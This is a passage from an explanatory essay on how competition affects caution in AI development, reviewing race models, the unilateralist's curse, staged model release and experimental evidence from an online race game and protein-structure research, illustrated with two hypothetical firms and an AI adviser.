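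Differences between firms can also protect the value of waiting. *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (Novy-Marx, 2007) found that firms that differ from one another still delay substantially under competition and pass up some investments that would be profitable on average. In property, for example, no two sites are perfect substitutes, and an owner whose land already earns rent gives up more by building on it. An AI company that serves hospitals with special requirements may likewise have more time to act on an objection than one of ten companies selling nearly identical payroll agents.

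Evidence from housing supports the view that competition makes firms wait less before investing. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, studied 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. Developers were 13% less likely to build when price volatility was one standard deviation higher, about the same effect as a 9% fall in prices. Nearby competitors weakened this effect. Among the 5% of homes with the most potential competitors, price volatility unrelated to the wider market had virtually no effect on when developers built.

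Bulan and colleagues also distinguished this effect from simple risk aversion, which would make developers cautious but would not explain why nearby competitors made them less so. The comparison with AI is looser because a property developer who waits learns about prices just by watching the market, whereas a company worried about a flaw learns little unless it uses the delay to run better tests. A rival's early release can increase what Arden loses by waiting, but it doesn't reduce the 31% chance that Arden's own product will fail.

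## How a race turns delay into defeat

In the investment models described above, a hasty firm can harm its rivals only by taking their customers. Models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster that would hurt everyone, including careful firms. Researchers can use these models to calculate how much a careful firm loses by being careful and how much safer that makes everyone.

### Two teams and a choice of safety

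*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

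A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses

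safety = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if the result is above 1.

Suppose Arden and Brook are the only teams, and µ and *e* are both 1. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If Arden cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 51%. A win is worth 0.5 on average, because half of all wins end in disaster, so Arden would gain 0.005. But Arden would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be 0.01 less safe, so it would also lose 0.005. The two effects cancel out, so Arden keeps its safety level at 0.5. If both teams started from complete safety, the same cut would gain Arden 0.01 and reduce its payoff by only 0.005. Each team therefore starts cutting, and both end up with an expected payoff of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they would get from complete safety.

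Now suppose Arden's AI adviser objects to the danger and Arden quietly moves to complete safety, while Brook stays at 0.5. Arden wins only if its capability exceeds Brook's by more than 0.5, which happens one time in eight. Its expected payoff halves to 0.125. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%, because Brook usually wins.

The table shows the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Both µ and *e* are 1 unless the first column gives a different value.

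| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose from making a win unsafe. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. Teams also have less reason to take risks when enmity is lower, because losing is less painful, and when capability matters more (a higher µ), because skimping on safety gains them less.

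Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it has to take enough risk to discourage the runner-up. With an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster. This complicates the advice of Forethought's ideal adviser, who told the chief executive considering a pause to investigate rivals. Learning that a rival is far behind would support a pause, but learning that it is level would, in this model, be a reason to take more risk.

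### Slowing down where rivals can see it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms favour speed more and AGI is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a disaster would also hurt a firm that had stayed out of the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

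The same researchers found that a firm can benefit from slowing down if its commitment to do so is credible. UChicago Harris reports that competitors should respond by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off.

Suppose Arden commits itself to complete safety in its race with Brook, and Brook sees and believes this. Brook's best response is to raise its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. Brook is now the favourite, so it gains less from extra haste and loses more if its AI fails. Arden wins a third of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.33, compared with 0.25 when both teams raced. The chance of disaster falls to 12%. Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse commitments, but these results follow from the rules of their model.

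The same caution therefore halves Arden's payoff if Brook does not react, but raises it by a third if Brook does. An adviser that recommends a delay should also consider whether to announce it and how to make the announcement believable. Once Brook has slowed down, Arden could profit by secretly breaking its promise, and Brook knows this.

### When two firms can hold each other back

Armstrong's teams choose once, but real firms can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and further development risks a disaster that would end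 both firms' profits. When the risk is low, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does, but when the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because the firm that stops first knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. Both may race until disaster if they detect a stop too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is probably reckless and will never stop. Faster detection can even do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop.

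*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, *g*, while a firm at full speed advances at 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. A firm can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with safety research.

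A firm that paces gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. If its rival paces too, it gets back (1 − *g*)β. When the danger is constant, both firms therefore do better by pacing together if the yearly danger from racing is above

(1 − *g*)(α − β).

If the danger also exceeds (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

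Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 10%. The two thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year. If the danger is 3%, both firms race. If it is 7%, they may both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Advice to pace is then profitable if Brook will pace too, but costly if Brook will race regardless.

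Pacing may cost a leading firm little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paced until its rival caught up and then raced again would earn about 1.5% less than by racing throughout. A firm that cares only about profit would still refuse to pace.

Secrecy makes joint pacing harder to sustain. If firms can hide new models until release, one firm can speed up and build a lead before its rival notices. In the example with thresholds of 5% and 10%, suppose firms discount future profits by 15% a year and the danger is 6%. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that pacing can last only if each firm's progress becomes visible within about two years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could make progress visible sooner.

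Knowing more about rivals increases the danger in Armstrong's model but helps firms slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong's teams can use this knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to match a rival's pace, hurrying when the rival hurries and holding back when it holds back. Whether an adviser should help a leader learn more about rivals therefore depends on whether each side still has time to respond.

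### Three laboratories and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a numerical model of a race between three AI laboratories. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. In the model, arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating it to the prize by 2.5.

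When the laboratories race, they spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profit, they would spend 0.06% and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan stresses that the inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan assumed the 50% share, then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose that share. The model therefore cannot establish how fast real laboratories race, but it can help explain what would make them race that fast.

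The explanation starts with how much safety a laboratory demands in return for one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a month is worth accepting if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of receiving profits a month later. For a racing laboratory, the required reduction is

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the three terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%. They add up to about 8.3%, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

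The 0.5% is the hazard externality. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, so a delay has to remove three times as much danger before the laboratory considers it worthwhile. The 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize. A laboratory that speeds up improves its own chance of winning only by reducing the others', so the three gain nothing from this as a group.

Gan removes each force in turn to measure its effect. Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the contest remains but each laboratory counts all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%. The common rule, which removes both forces, lowers it to 6%. Removing the contest therefore accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points of the total reduction if Gan removes it first, but 27 if he removes it second. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65%. The two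 forces reinforce each other because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives every reason for speed three times as much weight relative to that danger.

The split depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the hazard externality matters more. If the chance is below about 12%, the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a contest.

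Gan also considers what happens if one laboratory alone slows to the common rule's pace. Its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The cautious laboratory arrives about four years after its rivals, and by the model's formulas its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%.

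Its expected payoff falls much less, by about a fifth, because all three laboratories are more likely to survive. In a milder slowdown, a laboratory that cuts its research share to 10% arrives about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning falls to 19%. But the chance of catastrophe also falls, to 68%, so its expected payoff is only 1% or 2% lower. Gan does not report these payoffs, but they follow from the paper's formulas and results. A leader who cares mainly about winning would see the ten-month delay as a disaster, while one who also counts the chance of survival would be almost indifferent to it. Under the common rule, every laboratory's expected payoff would more than triple.

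Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about how rivals would respond to restraint. When one of three laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each of them will have anyway. If it is worth less, they speed up.

Gan finds that one arrangement besides a common rule would remove both forces. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance the technology of all three, so each would take into account all the danger its research adds. The laboratories would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Real publication would work less well, because laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. In this model, the September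 2026 White House accord on AI would not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

Many people see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. A philosophy teacher disputes this in the online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, which says the usual argument is that if we don't build it, they will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with a prisoner's dilemma between two states and change the payoffs in three steps. The table shows one state's payoffs.

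| Version | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change reflects risks that even the winner of a race would face, such as losing control of AI, a preventive attack by the losing side and a less stable nuclear balance. Faster development also leaves researchers less time to work on the safety of each generation of AI. The second change reflects doubts that winning would let a state dominate the others. Dominance might require a very large lead, which rivals could reduce by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. The third change reflects the benefits of cooperation, including joint safety research and agreements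 that each side can verify.

The final version is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. If the final numbers were taken literally, holding back would be worthwhile when the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three.

However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes never remove the penalty for being the only side to hold back. In every version, a state gets 0 if only its rival races and at least 1 if both do. Even after the second change, racing never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but argue that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes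 a rival more likely to race.

They also argued in 2025 that states were not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and anyone could download many of the leading models. Even if they were right about states, AI companies may already be racing, as the executives and researchers Axios described in 2026 believe.

### Which assumptions create the penalty

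A careful firm loses most when the prize goes to whoever finishes first. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan assumes that the winner takes everything, which gives firms and states a strong reason to move early. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) also allow for a reason to wait. In their model, two firms choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it for longer. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, but everyone then learns whether its system is safe. If the two systems are similar, the other firm also learns a lot about the safety of its own.

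When being first is valuable enough, both firms may release too early. When the advantage is smaller and tests are unreliable, each may wait for the other to take the risk, and the firms may release later than would be best for them jointly. Arden benefits from waiting because Brook's customers discover the fault in a similar product, and Arden can then correct its own. But similarity can also encourage haste, because if Arden's system is safe, Brook's similar system is probably safe too, and Arden will face a strong competitor unless it releases first. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period, so waiting for a rival to test the danger makes little sense if the failure of the rival's system could destroy both firms.

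The penalty for caution also depends on how widely the harm spreads. In most of these models, one firm's disaster also ruins its rivals, so Arden cannot win over Brook's customers after Brook fails. Tan points out that when a catastrophe harms the loser as much as the winner, it does not affect the comparison between racing and waiting. The assumption of shared harm fits a loss of control over advanced AI much better than it fits a payment agent. If Brook's agent sends money to strangers, Brook and its customers bear most of the damage, and Arden may gain from it. Models of shared disaster therefore overstate the penalty for caution when a firm's mistakes mostly hurt the firm itself.

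The models also assume that making AI safer slows development. In Armstrong's model, a team's score falls by one point for every point of safety, so an adviser who finds a quicker way to make a product equally safe would reduce the penalty. But competitors can use part of that improvement to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66%.

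Delay helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. If the laboratories in Gan's model learned nothing about safety over time, a slower pace would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not slow them down.

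## How the better-informed competitor can lose

In the race models above, a careful firm loses because it is slower than its rivals. Even without any delay, a firm can lose if it follows good advice to drop a project while a less well-informed rival carries on.

### A research race in which one firm knows more

Awaya and Krishna (2021), in *Startups and Upstarts*, model an established firm and a startup that are trying to develop the same innovation, which may turn out to be impossible. Each firm starts with a private opinion about whether the innovation is feasible, and the established firm's opinion is more reliable. The firms are otherwise identical. If the innovation is feasible, each firm still working on it succeeds at random, at the same average rate. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm that quits cannot return, and its rival sees it quit.

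It makes sense to continue as long as

chance that the innovation is feasible × yearly success rate × prize > yearly cost.

Suppose Arden is the established firm, and its AI adviser judges feasibility correctly 80% of the time. Brook is the startup, and its founders' hunch is correct 60% of the time. Before either firm forms an opinion, the innovation has a 50% chance of being feasible. The prize is worth $100 million, research costs each firm $10 million a year, and a firm working alone on a feasible innovation would need a year on average. Research is then worth continuing as long as the chance of feasibility is above 10%.

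If Arden's adviser gives an unfavourable verdict, Arden puts the chance at 20%, which is still worth a try. Each month in which neither firm succeeds lowers that estimate. After about five months it is down to 10%, and Arden quits.

Brook infers from this that the verdict was unfavourable, because Arden would have stayed for at least 19 months after a favourable one. If Brook's own hunch was also unfavourable, it now puts the chance at 7% and quits at once. If its hunch was favourable, it puts the chance at 14% and works on alone until the tenth month.

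Arden could wait to learn what Brook thinks, but Brook would reveal a pessimistic hunch only by quitting in month 19. That would be too late to be useful, because even if Arden had known from the start that Brook was optimistic, the two firms together would have had reason to continue for only about seven months.

The table shows when each firm quits if neither has succeeded.

| Arden's adviser | Brook's hunch | Chance of feasibility, given both | Arden quits | Brook quits |
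|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 86% | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 73% | Month 19 | Month 19 |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 27% | Month 5 | Month 10 |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 14% | Month 5 | Month 5 |

The firms have equal chances of winning in every row except the third, where Brook wins 11.6% of the time and Arden 7.6%. Over all four cases, Arden, the better-informed firm, does slightly worse, winning 22.2% of the time compared with Brook's 23.1%. Leaving out interest, Arden's expected profit is $16.6 million and Brook's is $16.8 million.

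In this model, a company can lose ground to a worse-informed rival and still be right to consult its adviser. If Arden had no information at all, its expected profit would fall further, to $14.7 million, because it would spend longer on ideas that cannot work. Awaya and Krishna prove the result in general and advise established firms not to dismiss their experienced researchers.

### What the result depends on

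Arden is at a disadvantage because Brook gains a lot by waiting for Arden's verdict, while Brook's hunch is too unreliable for Arden to wait for. When firms in Awaya and Krishna's model could quit in secret, neither could learn from the other, and the better-informed firm earned more.

Visibility had a better effect in Fudenberg and Koh's race, where a firm knew that if it stopped, its rival would notice and stop too. Both firms in that race feared the same disaster. Here, Brook risks only its research budget, so its project may still be worth pursuing after Arden exits.

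The adviser also has to be good but fallible. If it were right more than about 93% of the time, an unfavourable verdict would outweigh Brook's optimism and Brook would give up too. The firms would also do equally well if Brook's hunch were no better than a coin toss. If the two firms have similarly good information, there can be another equilibrium in which the established firm learns more and wins more often. The startup's advantage is the only possible outcome when the gap in information is large enough, as it is in the example.

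It also matters whether only one firm can win the prize. *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016) studies two players, one better informed at the start, who see each other's efforts and results. In the equilibrium Dong constructed, the informed player's effort encourages the uninformed player to keep trying, which in turn encourages the informed player.

All of this is theory, and a startup's victory is poor evidence that its rival lost by knowing too much, because startups may beat established firms for other reasons. An established firm may gain less from an innovation that replaces its own product, for example. Awaya and Krishna cite a study of disk-drive makers in which this effect explained about 60% of the turnover between firms. *Of Academics and Creative Destruction* (Kolev, Haughey and colleagues, 2022) explains startups' success by the opposite assumption,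 that the inventor knows something others do not.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Good advice can also fail to prevent a harm when any one of several actors can cause it alone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, imported a dozen or two, thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants became a major pest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse". When everyone acts on their own estimate of an action's value and any one person can carry it out, the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether it happens.

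Suppose *N* laboratories are each able to release a dangerous model, and each has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of error, the chance that all five hold back is 59% (0.9⁵), so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. With 20 laboratories, that chance is 88%.

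If Arden is one of the five and follows an adviser that is never wrong, the chance falls only to 34%, because the other four can still make the mistake. If all five had advisers that cut their chance of error to 1%, the overall chance would fall to 5%. Arden's protection therefore depends almost entirely on the advice the other laboratories take.

Every actor in this model wants what is best for everyone, and their estimates are right on average. As more people make estimates, the average gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to rise further above it. Real laboratories also want the prize, so some might release an AI model they consider slightly too dangerous, which would push the chance above 41%.

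The calculation also assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all five always reached the same conclusion, perhaps because they read the same misleading test results, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10%, but none of them would object to it.

The curse and the research race involve different losses. In the race, Brook is sensible to continue its research after Arden quits, and Arden may miss a prize worth having. Under the curse, a laboratory makes a mistake by releasing a dangerous model. Arden is right not to release it, but the harm still falls on everyone. If the release also won the rival the market, Arden would suffer both losses.

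### Sharing findings and deferring to others

Sharing information would remove Arden's disadvantage in the research race. If Arden and Brook told each other their opinions at the start, they would stop at the same time in every case, and each could expect about $16.8 million. But when its adviser's verdict is favourable, Arden has a reason to lie, because it would like Brook to believe the idea is a dead end. Brook would therefore need to see the tests behind the verdict, which Arden may not want to show a competitor.

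A laboratory that has found a danger has more reason to share what it knows, because it suffers if others miss it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing the details may itself be dangerous, and that people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree. Sharing a solution may work better than sharing a warning. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, if one state learned how to align AI and published its methods, other states would probably adopt them.

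Another remedy requires no communication. The winner of an auction is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so a careful bidder bids less than her own estimate. Similarly, a laboratory about to release a model can ask how far to trust its favourable estimate if every other laboratory has decided against releasing. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, where the errors in the estimates are about as large as the differences between good and bad projects, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but one of four actors should do so only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. An AI adviser could make this correction for its user if it knew roughly how many others had faced the same choice.

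The laboratories could also put the release to a vote. For a dangerous model to win a majority, at least three of the five would have to misjudge it, and the chance of that is 0.9% if their errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought", since the losing side must accept the result but can keep its opinion. Biologists did something similar when they suspended research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until they agreed on safety guidelines the following year. The arrangement fails if one laboratory votes but intends to release the model whatever the result. Requiring every laboratory to agree to a pause would create the reverse problem, because the laboratory most pessimistic about the pause could block it.

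*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when groups of AI agents vote to approve or reject a proposal, both majority rule and unanimity protect less as the agents' errors become more alike. If all five laboratories always judged alike, the chance that a majority would approve a dangerous model would return to 10%. This is a drawback of giving every laboratory the same AI adviser.

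*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) generally favours the median judgement because it resists manipulation and tends towards the truth in large groups. But if people are known to lean one way, the paper recommends moving the cut-off to compensate. For example, laboratories that tend to underestimate danger could require four votes out of five to deploy.

### When acting alone is harmless or useful

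Deference can do harm, because some people who defied the majority were right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov as examples and argues that social pressure and punishment already discourage independent action enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done more harm than good in the past. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that pressure to conform has weakened in science.

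Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, looks instead at what happens after someone acts. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should send it for further development even if it may have side effects, because many later tests are designed to catch them. The curse is dangerous where no such checks exist. Armstrong singles out rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI combines all three. On this view, Arden should worry less about being the most optimistic company when releasing a payment agent it can switch off than when publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

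Holding back can still be worthwhile even if someone else may act later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to publish a model that could help both attackers and defenders, such as software maintainers. Withholding it delays only those who can't get a similar model elsewhere. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, compared with 1.43 years for defenders, so withholding delays defenders longer. But it also stops casual attackers, who have few alternatives. Withholding is most useful when casual misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

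A laboratory can also give defenders the model first. With baseline figures, Commey's formula gives a typical defender with a one-year head start about a 70% chance of putting protections in place before sophisticated attackers catch up. The chance falls to 11% if defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares an early release to defenders with an immediate public release for several generations of Anthropic's models. The early release was better in 80% to 95% of simulations, with the highest figure for Claude Mythos Preview. These results depend on the laboratory having a lead, which a rival can end at any time by publishing a similar model.

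In the research race, Arden may also have a more profitable use for its money. During the five months when Brook works alone, Brook can expect to earn about $1.20 for every dollar it spends. If Arden moves its researchers to a project that returns $1.50 per dollar on average, it can expect to gain more by quitting than Brook can by persisting, although Brook will still earn more if it wins the prize. Awaya and Krishna's model leaves out such alternatives, so it understates the value of quitting for a company with many good ideas and few engineers.

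Discouraging advice leads some founders to quit. Howell (2017), in *Learning from Feedback*, compared startups that lost in 96 competitions, in some of which entrants privately learned how they ranked. Negative feedback made founders about 26% more likely to abandon their ventures. In some trials, founders trained to test their ideas also dropped weak ones. Whether founders gained by quitting depends on what they did next and how often the judges were wrong.

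## Experiments and data on how rivalry changes caution

The race models described above assume that competitors work out their best choice and make it. Researchers have also studied how people behave when they have rivals, in an online game, in science and in business.

### A race between two strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps won £2, and a tie split the prize. Each unsafe choice also earned a few pence more than a safe one.

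Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had made unsafe choices half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table shows a player's average earnings if both players make the same choice in every round, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

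| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £2.19 | £1.22 |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £0.97 | £0.54 |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £0.24 | £0.14 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe development yields a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, it yields a higher payoff only against an unsafe rival, so each player has to guess what the other will do, as in a stag hunt.

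Choosing safe in every round is still a poor plan, because a rival can choose unsafe once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, one unsafe choice gives the rival only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple rules and found that starting safe and then copying the rival's last move was best at 90% risk. At the lower risks, starting unsafe was best.

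The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's choices among six gambles to predict how often they chose unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe about 56% of the time, and their choices among the gambles had no detectable relationship to how often they did so. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose players chose unsafe 64% of the time.

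Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what else might explain the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. They estimated how a player's odds of choosing unsafe changed with the rival's last move and with the player's lead. In the table, a positive coefficient means more unsafe play. In models with interactions, the coefficient for a player's lead applies when both players have just chosen safe.

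| Model | Rival's last move was unsafe | Each extra step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Without interactions | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| The same, with the player's first choice | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| With interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| The same, with the player's first choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model, with interactions | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

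In the first four models, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival, but in the preregistered model they were only 1.3 times as high. That model allows for lasting differences between pairs, so the larger estimates may partly reflect pairs that started rushing early and kept doing it.

The evidence that players rush when they fall behind is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this claim. The estimated effect of being ahead changes sign between models. In the model that best supports the claim, each extra step ahead cuts the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter if both players have just chosen safe. But if a player has just chosen unsafe, a bigger lead is associated with slightly more unsafe play in the same model. The effect of a lead is hard to isolate because players also get ahead by making unsafe choices.

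The researchers caution that these associations do not show that one move caused the next. The players were anonymous strangers with about £2 at stake, and their haste endangered nobody else. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much rivalry reduced caution.

### Scientists who race and scientists who do not

Structural biology offers that comparison, because some of its scientists compete to publish first and others have little reason to. Scientists in the field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to study 20,434 proteins whose structures scientists had solved for the first time.

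The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it uploaded the finished structure, so Hill and Stein could measure speed. They measured quality by combining three standard scores: how detailed the X-ray data were, how well the structure fitted data that the team had set aside for checking, and how many of its bond angles were implausible. They counted a race whenever two teams had uploaded structures of the same or nearly the same protein before either structure became public.

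Scientists compete hardest over important proteins, so Hill and Stein also predicted how many citations each structure would attract. They used only facts available in advance, such as the organism a protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins near the top of this ranking were about 60% more likely than those near the bottom to be the subject of a race. Teams finished the top proteins' structures two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

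Adjusting for proteins' size and complexity, in case important ones are harder to solve, shrank the difference in quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, which aimed to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less to gain from being first. They spent slightly longer on important proteins than on others, and the quality of their structures was lower for important proteins, but by much less than for other scientists. The difference between the two kinds of scientist suggests that competition makes teams finish important proteins over four months sooner and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

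Other teams later made up most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the experiment from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The teams that repeated the work paid for it, so the teams that rushed had little reason to consider that cost.

The archive doesn't record what scientists believed about their rivals, so Hill and Stein ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked each to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others read that almost certainly nobody else was. Scientists who imagined a rival planned to submit a paper after 11 months, while the rest planned to submit after 17. Those with a rival were also less likely to say they would carry out checks such as repeating key experiments, but their average score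 for six such checks was only 3.4% lower.

Hill and Stein found similar effects on planned time in every other field they surveyed, from ecology to optics. The projects were imaginary, and only about one in ten of the structural biologists they contacted replied. The survey recorded whether scientists would do a check but not how thoroughly, so a rushed check could count as much as a careful one. Even so, the experiment isolates the effect of belief, because scientists cut their planned time by about a third even though no rival existed.

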